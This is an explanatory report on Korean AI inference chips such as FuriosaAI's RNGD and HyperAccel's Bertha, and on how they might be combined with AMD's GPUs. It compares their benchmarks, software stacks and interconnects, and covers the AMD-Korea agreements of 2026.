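The chip's basic operation is tensor contraction. A tensor is a table of numbers with any number of dimensions, and a contraction multiplies two tensors along a dimension they share and adds up the products. In the shop's assistant, one tensor might hold the data for *b* customers, each with *l* tokens. The model describes each token with *e* numbers. A second tensor holds *e* × *f* weights. The contraction produces *b* × *l* × *f* numbers, and Kim and colleagues write it as *ble,ef→blf*. Ordinary matrix multiplication is the simplest case, in which both tensors have two dimensions.

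GPUs and many other accelerators cut this work into small two-dimensional blocks of fixed size. If a circuit always multiplies 16 rows at a time and only five customers are waiting for their next token, 11 of the rows are wasted. Small blocks also give the chip fewer chances to reuse each number it fetches.

RNGD has eight processing elements, each with 32 MB of SRAM. Each element divides its SRAM and arithmetic circuits into 64 slices, and every slice has half a megabyte of its own. (The element actually has 65, so that one can fail in manufacturing without ruining the chip.) Choi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *FuriosaAI RNGD*, explain how an operation passes through them:

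1. Before the service starts, the compiler, the software that turns a model into instructions for the chip, decides how to spread each tensor over the slices and in what order each slice will work through its share.
2. While the slices are busy with one operation, a separate copying engine brings the data for the next one from HBM into SRAM.
3. Each slice reads its SRAM in the planned order. A network between the slices can send the same data to many of them at once, so a single read can supply them all.
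4. The arithmetic circuits multiply and add. Other circuits can apply further functions to the results straight away, without first putting them back in memory.
5. The slice writes the results to SRAM in the arrangement that the next operation needs. If two neighbouring operations need different arrangements, the compiler has to insert an extra step to convert one into the other.

The compiler can also regroup the slices. When many customers use the same weights, it can send each piece of data to a large group of slices. For attention, it can split the slices into smaller groups that work in parallel. In an example from Kim and colleagues, each attention head (one of the parallel sets of calculations in a layer) uses 16 slices.

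A GPU makes more of these decisions while it runs. Its hardware switches among thousands of small tasks, running whichever ones have their data, and its caches automatically keep recently used data. This works for almost any program, including kinds nobody had in mind when the GPU was designed, but the scheduling and caching circuits take up space and power. On RNGD the timing is fixed in advance, so the compiler can predict how long each possible plan would take and how much power it would use, then pick the best. The plan still leaves some room for change, because the number of customers and the length of their prompts can vary between runs.

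GPU programmers also write code that keeps intermediate results on the chip, so the difference isn't absolute. RNGD's 256 MB of SRAM can hold less than 1% of a model with 32 billion one-byte weights, so the chip still has to read the weights from HBM for every decode step. Careful scheduling reduces how often intermediate results move to and from HBM and helps the chip use its full memory bandwidth, but it can't raise that bandwidth.

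It also makes customers depend heavily on FuriosaAI's compiler. In *RNGD outperforms RTX Pro 6000 with the latest SDK* (2026), FuriosaAI reports that one month of software work raised the output of the model Qwen3-32B on four cards from about 750 tokens a second to about 1,100, with 32 requests at a time. It also reports that the number of users the system could serve rose 8.2 times, from 5.8 to 47.5. This increase looks much larger because FuriosaAI sets a minimum speed for each user, apparently 30 tokens a second. With 32 users, the old software missed that minimum, giving each user about 23 tokens a second, while the new software met it with 34.

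### HyperAccel and cheaper memory

HyperAccel's chip, Bertha, uses LPDDR, the memory found in phones and laptops, instead of HBM. LPDDR is cheaper and easier to buy, but slower. According to ServerNews' *Корейский стартап HyperAccel представил ускорители Bertha для ИИ-инференса* (2026), HyperAccel says it compensates by matching the amount of arithmetic circuitry to the rate at which the memory can supply data, and by arranging the data to move as little as possible. It claims that the chip can use up to 90% of its hardware during inference.

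HyperAccel in effect leaves out the circuits that a GPU doesn't use during decode. However, the 90% figure measures how much of the chip is in use, and a small chip can be slow even when all of it is in use.

A 512-bit connection to LPDDR5X, about the widest in current laptop processors, can read roughly 550 GB a second, a little over a third of RNGD's speed. A card with that connection could produce at most 68 tokens a second for one customer with an 8-billion-weight model, and fewer than eight with the shop's 70-billion-weight model. Bertha's figures may differ, but any LPDDR design has the same trade-off.

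Such a card would do better with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. K-EXAONE, from LG AI Research, has 236 billion weights but uses 23 billion per token. At four bits per weight, the imaginary card would read about 12 GB per token and could generate nearly 50 tokens a second for one customer, if it had enough memory to hold the whole model. The advantage shrinks as more customers share the card, because their tokens need different weights.

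Bertha is newer to the market than RNGD. Wang (2026), in *SEMIFIVE begins HyperAccel chip production on Samsung 4nm as capacity tightens*, reported the start of mass production in September. Semifive is a Korean company that prepares other firms' chip designs for manufacture and manages their production. Samsung's foundry makes Bertha on a 4-nanometre line that was already at full capacity, which may limit how fast HyperAccel can expand.

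Of the four companies' chips, Bertha looks like the most natural partner for an AMD GPU. HyperAccel designed it for the reading-heavy work of decode, and it has little spare arithmetic capacity, so it should be poor at prefill, where a GPU is strongest. This is an inference from the design, and HyperAccel would still have to confirm it in a test.

### DEEPX and Mobilint outside the data centre

DEEPX's main product, the DX-M1, is a small chip that performs about 25 trillion 8-bit operations a second using a few watts. Samsung's foundry makes it on a 5-nanometre process. DEEPX sells it on a module about the size of a laptop's solid-state drive, with 4 GB of LPDDR memory, for cameras, robots and factory equipment. Hyundai Motor Group's robotics laboratory is one of DEEPX's partners.

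Mobilint's larger chip, Aries, is for local servers and industrial PCs. It performs about 80 trillion operations a second, and a card with one Aries and up to 16 GB of LPDDR memory is rated at 25 watts. Mobilint also makes a smaller chip, Regulus, for devices that run on a few watts.

These chips are good at recognising what is in an image. A model that finds people or damaged parts in a video may have only 25 million weights. At one byte per weight, reading them for 30 frames a second takes 0.75 GB a second, which ordinary memory easily supplies. A language model with 8 billion weights of the same size would barely fit on the Aries card and would run slowly. It would need twice the memory that the DX-M1 module has.

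Combining AMD's data-centre GPUs with DEEPX or Mobilint chips makes little technical sense, except perhaps for services that analyse a lot of video. The Korean chips are better suited to working with AMD's PC and industrial processors. Even there, AMD is partly a competitor, since its Ryzen AI laptop processors contain an NPU that performs about 50 trillion operations a second. A Korean chip would be more useful in a machine with an older or simpler AMD processor.

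### What each data-centre chip can hold

Rebellions' current data-centre chip, Rebel100, combines four pieces of silicon in one package and is rated at 600 watts. Rebellions showed it as Rebel-Quad in August 2025. The table compares Rebel100 and RNGD with the MI455X, the GPU in AMD's Helios, using AMD's January 2026 figures for that GPU. The last four rows use the shop's example from the previous section: a 70 GB model, a 10,000-token prompt and a KV cache of 3.3 GB per customer. They assume perfect efficiency and, for RNGD, two cards that share the work without delay.

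| | RNGD | Rebel100 | AMD MI455X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry and process | TSMC, 5 nm | Samsung, 4 nm | TSMC, 2 nm and 3 nm |
| Memory | 48 GB HBM3 | 144 GB HBM3E | 432 GB HBM4 |
| Read speed | 1.5 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s | 19.6 TB/s |
| Peak FP8 operations per second | 512 trillion | about 2,000 trillion | about 20,000 trillion |
| Chips needed to hold the shop's model | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Shortest prefill time on those chips | 1.4 s | 0.7 s | 0.07 s |
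| Fastest decode for one customer | 41 tokens/s | 65 tokens/s | 267 tokens/s |
| Customers whose KV caches fit | 7 | 22 | 110 |

The MI455X is faster at both stages, but its lead is much bigger in prefill. It has about 39 times RNGD's arithmetic speed and 13 times its read speed. If a data centre owned both, it would make sense to give the GPU the prompts and the NPUs the answers, even though the GPU could produce the answers faster too. Buying RNGD cards for decode would be worthwhile only if thirteen of them cost less to buy and run than one MI455X.

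RNGD was designed for more than decode. Its arithmetic and memory are equally busy at about 340 operations per byte, almost the same as for the imaginary accelerator in the previous section, so most of its arithmetic would also be idle during decode. The figure for AMD's MI455X GPU is about 1,020, so RNGD is better balanced for decode, but it still has a lot of circuitry that a chip built only for decode could leave out.

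FuriosaAI spreads models over more cards than they need. LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion 8-bit weights, would fit on one card with 16 GB to spare, but FuriosaAI's *EXAONE 4.0* says the company runs it on four. This leaves 160 GB for KV caches and gives four times the read speed of one card. FuriosaAI's *K-EXAONE* also describes running LG's 236-billion-weight model on four cards. Its weights are stored in four bits each and take up at least 118 GB of the cards' 192 GB.

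A model with a trillion weights needs about 500 GB of memory even at four bits per weight, which is more than an eight-card RNGD server has, though two MI455X chips could hold it. RNGD therefore suits mid-sized models of roughly 30 to 250 billion weights, which cover a good deal of what Korean companies run for themselves.

The output of FuriosaAI, Korea's leading independent NPU maker, is also small by AMD's standards. The 20,000 cards planned for 2026 would have the combined memory bandwidth of about 1,530 MI455X chips, or about 21 of AMD's Helios racks, which hold 72 chips each.

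### Speed and power in tests

FuriosaAI has published several tests that support the common claim that NPUs use less power than GPUs, but the size of the saving depends heavily on which GPU is used for comparison and how the tester measures power.

The early tests compared RNGD with GPUs that a buyer in late 2026 would be unlikely to consider. Kim and colleagues ran the small model Llama 2 7B with a range of prompt lengths and batch sizes. They reported 2.7 times the performance per watt of Nvidia's H100, from 2022, and 4.1 times that of its L40S, from 2023. A presentation by FuriosaAI (2024) gave a much smaller lead over the L40S with another small model, GPT-J 6B, in FP8. RNGD answered 11.5 queries a second at 185 watts and the L40S answered 12.3 at 320 watts, which gives RNGD about 1.6 times the performance per watt. The test followed a scenario from MLPerf, the industry's standard set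 of AI speed tests, but according to a note on the slide, MLPerf had not verified the result.

A test by LG AI Research helped RNGD's reputation more than any other. LG adopted the chip for its EXAONE models in 2025, after what FuriosaAI called months of evaluation. On four cards, handling one request at a time, EXAONE 3.5 32B produced 60 tokens a second with a 4,000-token context window and 50 with a 32,000-token window. LG found that RNGD delivered 2.25 times the performance per watt of LG's existing GPUs.

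The announcement does not name that GPU. FuriosaAI's current product page, describing LG's work, compares RNGD with the A100 and gives a ratio of 2.3. Nvidia has launched three generations of data-centre GPU since the A100. LG's result gave it a good reason to replace its old machines, but is little help in deciding whether to buy RNGD or a new GPU. LG also agreed to work with FuriosaAI to supply RNGD servers to LG's business customers, so it has some interest in the chip's success.

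The announcement doesn't give the number format either, so the speed is hard to judge. With 8-bit weights, 60 tokens a second means reading about 1.9 terabytes a second, less than a third of the combined memory bandwidth of four RNGD cards. With 16-bit weights, the speed would require nearly two thirds of that bandwidth, which would be a respectable result.

FuriosaAI's 2026 tests compare RNGD with a more relevant rival, Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell-generation card that went on sale in 2025. The Nvidia card has 96 GB of memory, twice as much as RNGD, and reads it at about the same speed. Nvidia's newest data-centre GPUs belong to the later Rubin generation, but FuriosaAI regards the RTX PRO 6000 as its direct competitor for models of about 32 billion weights. All three tests below ran Qwen3-32B on four cards of each kind.

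In April, FuriosaAI compared its RNGD cards with Nvidia's GPUs at equal response speed, the fairest basis for comparison, by counting how many users each server could give 40 tokens a second. A server with eight RNGD cards could serve 46 users, 12% more than the 41 served by one with eight GPUs. Nearly all of RNGD's advantage comes from the power figures FuriosaAI used, 3 kilowatts for its own server and 6.6 for Nvidia's, which mean that RNGD serves about 2.5 times as many users per kilowatt. In a rack limited to 15 kilowatts, it serves 2.8 times as many, because five RNGD servers fit but only two GPU servers, which leave 1.8 kilowatts unused.

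RNGD's advantage in power use is smaller in these whole-server ratings than in the card ratings. An RNGD card is rated at 180 watts against as much as 600, a difference of up to 3.3 times. The servers differ by about 2.2 times because their CPUs, ordinary memory, fans and network equipment also use power. Eight RNGD cards account for only 1,440 of their server's 3,000 watts.

FuriosaAI's *Benchmarking RNGD on Backend.AI* (August 2026) describes a joint test with Lablup, the Korean software company that also attended the roundtable. RNGD used 30% to 44% less power than the GPUs. With 256 simultaneous requests in FP8, it reached 95% of their output. Across all the loads tested, it produced 1.3 to 1.5 times as many tokens per watt. That saving is useful but well below the factor of two in FuriosaAI's marketing, probably because the GPUs were running below their maximum power for much of the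 time.

RNGD also started answering faster. With up to 32 requests at once, it produced the first token in under a second, while the GPUs took more than 2.9 seconds. That is a surprisingly good result for prefill, and for a customer-service assistant, this speed might matter more than electricity costs.

A later comparison on FuriosaAI's product page uses newer software on both sides. It shows RNGD producing 1.66 times as many tokens per kilowatt as the GPU server when each user gets 37 tokens a second. FuriosaAI again used the servers' rated power, this time 3.0 kilowatts for RNGD and 6.5 for the GPU server. Because the GPU server's rating is 2.17 times as high, the RNGD server produced only about 77% as many tokens at this speed. If RNGD's real power saving were the 30% to 44% from August instead of the 54% implied by the ratings, it would produce 1.1 to 1.4 times as many tokens per kilowatt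 as the GPU server at the same speed.

That last range mixes two tests with different settings, so it is only a rough estimate, but it is probably closer than the headline figure to what a data centre would see on its electricity bill. In October, when FuriosaAI repeated its claim of twice as many users per kilowatt, Peddie noted that the company had not specified the model, batch size, number format or response time, and advised buyers to wait for independent tests.

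All these tests compare RNGD with Nvidia's GPUs, and AMD's newest GPU may be harder to beat. An RNGD server reads 4 terabytes of data per second for each kilowatt of rated power. A Helios rack, with 72 MI455X chips, would fall to that rate only if it drew about 350 kilowatts, and it very likely draws much less. Decode speed is limited by how fast chips can read data from memory, so using RNGD cards for decode in a Helios system might raise the power bill.

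RNGD's advantage is greater in older buildings. Many data centres can supply only about 15 kilowatts to a rack and have no liquid cooling, so they couldn't install a Helios rack. They could put five RNGD servers in a rack, or a mix of RNGD servers and AMD's smaller air-cooled GPU machines.

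## The software and connections that join chips from different makers

An operator could put RNGD servers and AMD GPU servers in one rack today and send each server separate requests. Splitting a single request between them is much harder, because the GPU has to output its results in a form the NPU can use and one scheduler has to direct both. *South Korea, AMD team up to integrate homegrown NPUs* (Wang, 2026) reports that the South Korean government hopes the joint system it agreed on with AMD in July will give Korean chipmakers a practical reference design and a way into the global supply chain.

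### The layers of software

In the shop's server, five layers of software lie between the customer's question and the circuits that do the arithmetic.

| Layer | Its job | What AMD supplies | What an NPU maker has to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler | Picks a machine for each request | ATOMesh | A way to report how busy its chips are and which KV caches they hold |
| Inference server | Groups requests into batches and manages their KV caches | Versions of vLLM and SGLang, and its own server, ATOM | A plug-in for vLLM or SGLang, or a server of its own |
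| Model framework | Describes the model as a series of operations | A version of PyTorch | A connection from PyTorch to its compiler |
| Compiler and kernels | Turn the operations into instructions for the chip | The HIP programming language, a compiler and libraries of kernels | All of it |
| Driver | Lets the operating system control the chip and its memory | The amdgpu driver | All of it |

PyTorch, vLLM and SGLang are open-source programs that no chipmaker owns. A developer writing a model in PyTorch can multiply two tensors without specifying how a particular chip should do it. Those instructions are in a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on one kind of chip. Good kernels are hard to write, and a slow one for a common operation such as attention can leave much of an expensive accelerator's computing capacity unused.

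AMD released a new version of ROCm on 5 October, two days before Su's visit. AMD's *ROCm Core SDK 10.1.0 release notes* (2026) list PyTorch 2.14.0, vLLM 0.29.0 and SGLang 0.5.18 among the programs this version supports. The previous release supported vLLM 0.27.0. An NPU maker with a vLLM plug-in has to keep up with the same vLLM changes with far fewer engineers.

Even AMD struggles to keep software support up to date for its own chips. The October lists of supported GPUs for vLLM and SGLang leave out the MI455X, although AMD had begun shipping it. In July, Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) reported in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that AMD had missed its target for nightly tests of both programs on the new GPU. They expected the tests by October. The first Helios customers are probably using software that AMD supplies separately.

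### What an open ROCm allows

A Korean NPU can't run ROCm programs, even though ROCm is open source. ROCm's compiler produces instructions for AMD's GPUs, and a FuriosaAI chip uses different instructions and arranges its memory differently. FuriosaAI could use the published code as a model for its own compiler, but it would still have to write the part that generates instructions for its chip.

Compatibility is narrow even among AMD's own products. The MI455X has a completely different instruction set from the MI355X, according to Shan and colleagues, so AMD has to write and test separate kernels for the two. In AMD's Ryzen laptop processors, ROCm supports the graphics circuits, while AMD has supplied separate software for the NPU on the same chip.

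A software company can take part in ROCm by making its product work well on AMD's GPUs and contributing improvements to the code. An NPU maker would do better to work one layer up, on PyTorch and vLLM. An operator could then run the same inference server on both kinds of chip, using ROCm on AMD's GPUs and the Korean company's software on its NPUs. Rebellions already has a vLLM plug-in, and FuriosaAI's own server offers a programming interface compatible with vLLM's.

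AMD could help by accepting code for Korean chips into ATOMesh and testing it with every new version. Without regular tests, a change to vLLM can break a working connection. 권 of iNews24 reports that AMD promised Korean developers more training, tools and computing time at its Seoul event on 4 November. This support is for using AMD's technology, so it will probably help the software firms more than the NPU makers.

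### Making one chip's KV cache readable on another

If an AMD server does the shop's prefill and an RNGD server does the decoding, both must run the same model, split text into tokens the same way, and handle each token's position the same way. Many models record a token's position by rotating the numbers in its key. If one program rotates the key before storing it and the other rotates it again after reading it, the answer will be nonsense.

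Chips can also use different number formats, even when they come from the same maker. AMD's MI300X, from 2023, uses a different 8-bit format from the later MI355X, and the same bits represent half the value on the older chip. The difference can be larger with 4-bit numbers. A 4-bit number can take very few values, so chips store a shared scale for each block of numbers and multiply every number in the block by it. Shan and colleagues compare two such formats. MXFP4, which AMD adopted, uses one scale for every 32 numbers, and that scale must be a power of two. Nvidia's NVFP4 uses one scale for every 16 numbers, stored as an 8-bit floating-point number, plus another scale for the whole tensor.

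The 4-bit formats MXFP4 and NVFP4 interpret the same scale byte differently. In MXFP4, a scale byte of 125 means 0.25, so a stored 3 becomes 0.75. In NVFP4, the same byte means 416, so the 3 becomes 1,248 before the chip applies the tensor's scale. The MI355X's matrix circuits handle MXFP4 but not NVFP4, while the MI455X's handle both. Developers increasingly store weights in NVFP4, so the MI455X should be easier to combine with other companies' chips, although KV caches more often use 8 or 16 bits.

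Two chips may store identical numbers in different orders. vLLM stores a cache in blocks of a fixed number of tokens, often 16. An NPU may need the same data spread over its memory channels, as in the Daejeon experiment, or arranged in the read order set by its compiler.

The two servers may also divide the model differently. The shop's model has 80 layers with eight KV heads each. If four GPUs share the prefill by dividing the heads, each holds two heads from every layer. An RNGD server could give each of its eight cards one head from every layer, so every GPU would send data to two cards. If the RNGD server instead gave each card ten whole layers, every GPU would send part of its cache to all eight cards. The cache for a 10,000-token prompt totals 3.3 GB either way, but the second layout makes the transfers more complicated.

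AMD has most of the software for splitting prefill and decode between its own GPUs. ATOMesh sends the two stages to different machines, favours machines that already hold a useful cache, and moves caches with either AMD's MoRI-IO or the open-source program Mooncake. In June the SGLang project added a nightly test with one MI355X machine for prefill and another for decode. A Korean company would need a connection to one of these transfer programs and a driver that lets the network card write directly to the NPU's memory. This is manageable for a company that controls its own driver, and much more realistic than making an NPU run ROCm.

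### The physical links

The cache also needs a fast path. Speeds below are theoretical maximums in each direction, with PCIe and CXL using 16 lanes.

| Link | What it joins | Speed per accelerator | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe 5.0 | CPU, accelerators and other cards in a server | 64 GB/s | Common in current servers; RNGD uses it |
| PCIe 6.0 | The same | 128 GB/s | New; the MI455X supports it |
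| Ethernet | Servers and racks | 50 GB/s with one 400-gigabit card; 200 GB/s with two 800-gigabit cards | The faster arrangement is the usual one planned for Helios |
| UALink over Ethernet | GPUs within a Helios rack | 1,800 GB/s | Part of Helios |
| CXL on PCIe 6.0 | Processors and shared memory | 128 GB/s | Early switches and memory products |

FuriosaAI's RNGD cards already connect to AMD's CPUs over PCIe. One server could hold both GPUs and NPUs, but FuriosaAI and AMD each sell complete eight-accelerator machines. Connecting two of those over Ethernet is simpler and lets each machine keep its own cooling and power supply.

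Ethernet works with equipment from many suppliers, and AMD's new network card, Vulcano, follows an open standard for AI networks. The card spreads a large transfer's packets over several paths and writes them into GPU memory as they arrive, even out of order. If some packets go missing, it resends only those. The closest precedent for a mixed system is the one AMD and Cerebras announced in July, but Tom's Hardware noted at the time that they had not explained how their machines would be connected.

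UALink is an open standard for connecting accelerators so that they can use one another's memory directly. AMD, Intel, Microsoft and other companies published the first version in April 2025. Helios sends UALink's messages over Ethernet hardware, and any of its 72 GPUs can reach any other through a single switch (Cozma, Nockert and Nintonito, 2026, *AMD's Instinct MI455X*). This connection gives each GPU nine times the bandwidth of its two network cards.

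AMD had to use Broadcom's Ethernet switches because suitable UALink switches were not ready. Shan and colleagues also reported that each Helios rack needed more than 550 extra chips to strengthen its signals, and that AMD was having trouble making the connections reliable as it increased production. By October, Su said shipments had begun, 권 of iNews24 reported.

RNGD has only a PCIe connection, so it can't join this network, but UALink could matter for the next generation of Korean chips. FuriosaAI's work with Broadcom might make its third chip easier to connect to Helios, though a Korean chip would also need physical space in AMD's tightly packed rack. Nvidia offers outside chipmakers a rival link.

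CXL (Compute Express Link) uses the same wires as PCIe but lets a processor read and write memory elsewhere almost as if that memory were its own. With a CXL switch, several servers can share a pool of memory. Panmnesia, one of the start-ups at the roundtable, designs these switches and the circuits that other companies build into their chips to use CXL. It began offering samples of a CXL 3.2 switch in November 2025.

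A shared pool would be useful for keeping KV caches between a customer's questions, so that a machine doesn't have to repeat the prefill. It's too slow for decoding, because reading the shop's 3.3 GB cache through a 128 GB/s link would take 26 milliseconds for each token, roughly doubling the time per token on two RNGD cards. The pool is more attractive when caches are very large. In SemiAnalysis's tests with coding agents, half the requests had more than 88,000 tokens of input. A cache of that length for the shop's model would take up 29 GB.

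AMD originally planned to give each MI455X up to a terabyte of slower memory, which would have been a good place for such caches. Shan and colleagues say it dropped the plan because memory was in short supply. That increases the need for Panmnesia's approach, although a CXL pool needs memory chips from the same limited supply. An RNGD card would also have to reach the pool through the server's CPU.

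### How far ROCm trails CUDA

Nvidia has added thousands of kernels and many tools to CUDA since releasing it in 2007. When a new kind of model appears, researchers usually write the first fast code for it on Nvidia's chips, and AMD then has to catch up. Critics have long complained that AMD does so late and with too many bugs.

SemiAnalysis, which describes itself as the most frequent reporter of bugs in ROCm, has made this case in the most detail. Its February benchmark, *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026), compared AMD's and Nvidia's GPUs. An engineer's summary, *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (2026), describes AMD's main weakness. AMD's MI355X did well when it ran prefill and decode on separate machines using 8-bit numbers, and at some speeds it beat Nvidia's B200. It fell far behind when engineers combined this split with 4-bit numbers and spread a mixture-of-experts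 model over many GPUs. A mixed system with Korean NPUs would need several such techniques to work together.

By July, SemiAnalysis had become much more optimistic. Shan and colleagues gave AMD "a great chance of success" if it solved its Helios production problems and gave its engineers enough GPUs for testing. AMD had caught up with the B200 on MiniMax M3, a new Chinese model, and had improved its basic reliability. AMD's *ROCm Becomes a First-Class Platform in the vLLM Ecosystem* reports that 37% of vLLM test groups passed on AMD GPUs in mid-November 2025 and 93% passed two months later.

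Shan and colleagues think a better measure is how many tests can block a faulty change from entering vLLM. Their measure seems fairer, because a test that only records a failure does little for the customer who installs the faulty version. AMD aimed to have at least 90% as many blocking tests as CUDA by July, but missed the target after its managers moved GPUs away from the vLLM team.

In August, SemiAnalysis introduced a harder test that replays real sessions with coding agents. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) ran their full set of benchmarks on more than 1,000 chips. On the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, AMD's MI355X matched Nvidia's B200 on performance per dollar until 21 August when both used popular open-source servers, SGLang for AMD and vLLM for Nvidia. Improvements to vLLM then put the B200 ahead. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* adds that the B200 had been ahead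 the whole time when it used SGLang. The MI355X was most competitive when it served few customers quickly and fell behind at high throughput.

AMD does better with ATOM, its own inference server. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* reports that on Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, the MI355X with ATOM beat Nvidia's much larger GB300 system on performance per dollar when answers took 40 to 60 seconds. But the GB300 was running vLLM, and most AI labs don't want to use ATOM for live services. A plug-in for vLLM would help Korean NPU makers reach more customers, but AMD's best speeds may first appear in ATOM.

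SemiAnalysis's figures for another Chinese model, GLM 5.3, show the difference between cost and electricity use. Each cell gives Nvidia's GB300 first and AMD's MI355X second.

| Speed for each user | Tokens per second per chip | Cost per million tokens | Tokens per second per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 17,187 / 9,599 | $0.037 / $0.043 | 8.1 million / 4.6 million |
| Middle | 9,535 / 5,720 | $0.067 / $0.073 | 4.5 million / 2.7 million |
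| Highest | 5,558 / 4,325 | $0.115 / $0.096 | 2.6 million / 2.1 million |

SemiAnalysis found that AMD's GPU was 17% cheaper per token at the highest of the three speeds but produced fewer tokens per megawatt at every speed. Designers who want a mixed system to save electricity therefore can't assume that an AMD GPU is the best one to pair with an NPU. These figures reflect the hardware as well as the software, and both GPUs now have successors.

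Some of AMD's best results come from the MLPerf tests. In April the MI355X ran Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, at 92% to 104% of the speed of Nvidia's B300, according to StorageReview. In September a cluster of 512 MI355X GPUs came first on DeepSeek R1. But HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) notes that Nvidia entered its GB300 and GB200 systems with only 288 GPUs, so AMD's win doesn't show that its chips were each faster. Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system was also 95% faster than the GB300.

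AI may soon make the gap less important. In November, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had taken about three days to get prompt processing for one model working on the MI355X. *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* (Downing, 2026) reports that such work had previously taken up to a year and that the AI wrote almost all the kernels. Korean NPU makers could benefit even more than AMD, since they have fewer people to write kernels, but they would still need good documentation and plenty of spare chips for AI agents to test code on.

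### The four Korean software companies

Moreh's software replaces some standard kernels with faster ones. AMD invested in the company in 2023 alongside the Korean telecoms group KT. Moreh is useful to AMD where the ordinary open-source software performs badly on its GPUs, but AMD keeps improving that software. Shan and colleagues cite fixes that made the model Kimi K2.5 up to 18 times as responsive in under 30 days. AMD added those fixes to vLLM, where anyone can use them. On models that already run well, AMD's own kernels typically improve throughput on one server by only 8% to 20%. Moreh therefore has to beat the latest versions of vLLM and ATOM on the same GPUs, not just last year's software.

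Lablup's Backend.AI can manage accelerators from several makers in one pool. Lablup's August test with FuriosaAI is good evidence that the software can run a Korean NPU under load, but the test ran FuriosaAI's RNGD cards and the Nvidia GPUs separately. Lablup could already help an operator send some jobs to AMD's GPUs and others to RNGD cards, but the test didn't show that the software can pass a half-finished request between different makers' chips.

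Nota AI shrinks models partly by storing their weights in fewer bits. Upstage's Solar Open, for example, has about 100 billion weights. At 16 bits each they take up 200 GB and need five RNGD cards, while at four bits they take up a little over 50 GB and fit on two, with room left for KV caches. Compression can make a model's answers worse, so Nota AI has to test the result. It also has to choose a 4-bit format that the intended chip can read.

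The start-up whose work Jack Huynh wanted to see the day after the roundtable may be Nota AI, though it could also be Moreh. According to 권 of ZDNet Korea, Huynh told reporters in Seoul that smaller models now let PCs do work that once needed the cloud, which saves money and keeps data private.

Upstage brings models and customers. Since it plans to use both AMD's GPUs and RNGD, it will have to get its models working on both. That meets the first requirement for a shared KV cache, which is that both chips run the same model. Upstage's engineers could then try the handover with their own traffic and compare the cost with using either chip alone.

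## The research centre and the planned test cluster in Seoul

AMD, FuriosaAI and MangoBoost plan to build a cluster in Seoul in spring 2027 that combines AMD's CPUs and GPUs with a Korean NPU and a Korean DPU. They signed an MOU for the cluster on 4 November 2026, four weeks after Lisa Su's visit. The plan is the most specific result so far of the agreement AMD and the ministry signed in July. AMD's other large promise, an AI research centre with hundreds of researchers, is due by the end of 2026 but has no announced site or budget.

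### What AMD and the ministry signed in July

Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, and Su signed the July MOU in San Francisco at AMD's Advancing AI 2026 conference. MLex's summary of the ministry's official statement dates the signing to 23 July. That was a Thursday, the day of the week given in *AMD, science ministry team up to set up AI R&D center* (Nam, 2026). A photo caption in iNews24's *AMD "퓨리오사AI·망고부스트와 손잡고 내년 서울에 AI 인프라 구축"* (권, 2026) gives 29 July, but this can't be right because the ministry announced the signing on 27 July. Some Korean reports also tie the MOU to President Lee Jae Myung's San Francisco AI Summit, which took place the day after the signing, on 24 July, according to *President Lee to make Korea 'irreplaceable' in AI supply chains* (Nguyen, 2026).

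Nam describes two main terms. AMD would start preparing an "AI Center of Excellence" in Korea, where Korean companies, universities and research institutes could develop software for AI chips, test computing technology and do joint research on AMD's machines. The two sides would also develop and demonstrate a system that links AMD's CPUs and GPUs with Korean NPUs. They would bring in Korean makers of memory, DPUs, CXL equipment and the software that distributes work among machines. MLex reports a third term, under which AMD would give the country's National AI for Science Research Center computing power, software and specialist staff.

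AMD described the same agreement more cautiously, writing that it and the ministry "will explore" a combined system, whereas according to Nam they agreed to pursue one. They would also explore AI for robots and a "sovereign AI space", an online collection of Korean models and datasets optimised for AMD's platforms. A steering committee, with working groups under it, would oversee these programmes. AMD and the ministry left the scope, location and operating model of each programme to be decided later.

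Some of these terms help AMD at least as much as they help Korea. AMD expects the research centre to support its global AI software development, and a Korean model optimised for AMD's platforms gives customers another reason to buy AMD's GPUs. Neither would do much to help sell Korean NPUs, but the combined system is the part of the July agreement that could.

### A research centre without an address

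AMD presented a fuller plan at the ministry's roundtable in Seoul on 20 August. Money Today reports that AMD would first send resident engineers and project managers to the centre, then add staff by the end of 2027. Until then, it would rent out GPUs as a service to provide computing power. AMD also planned to install one Helios system in 2027 "once conditions are met", but did not name the conditions. A single Helios rack would be useful for research but small for a national AI programme. During 2026, AMD and the science research centre would check how well AMD's GPUs and ROCm suit scientific work, and AMD would begin supporting national science projects in 2027. On the day of the roundtable, AMD's Korean branch gave one of its AI Halo computers to KAIST, a leading science university.

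On 7 October Su added that AMD would hire hundreds of AI researchers to advance AI technology and support Korea's AI industry (quoted in 박, 2026, *한국 AI 생태계에 기여"…엔비디아·AMD, 韓 연구거점 구축*). AMD also said it would help train AI specialists at graduate level, according to Hyun.

AMD's August plan was to start with engineers and project managers and expand during 2027. If that plan still holds, AMD could meet its promised date by opening a small office in December and do most of the hiring later. Hundreds of researchers are therefore unlikely to be at work by the new year, although headlines that mention the opening and the hiring together give that impression. It is also unclear how many of the researchers would work with Korean chips, since AMD has plenty of its own software for them to improve.

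On 7 October Lim Moon-young, who represents a district of the south-western city of Gwangju in the National Assembly, proposed to Su that AMD put the research centre in Gwangju. ETNews reports that he suggested joint research and trials with Korean AI chip companies, the city's AI agency and the Gwangju Institute of Science and Technology, and promised to seek national funding and policy support. Keith Strier, AMD's senior vice president for global AI markets, was due to visit Lim's office on 3 November to discuss how AMD might invest in government-backed projects in chips, robotics and data centres.

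Gwangju could probably offer AMD more public money than Seoul, about 270 kilometres away, but most Korean AI start-ups are in or near Seoul, and hundreds of researchers would be easier to find there. AMD has not announced a choice. According to 권 of iNews24, Su used a video message on 4 November to describe a new centre that would work with Korean universities, start-ups and industry. AMD was still setting it up then, and it had apparently not opened by early December.

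### The November agreement

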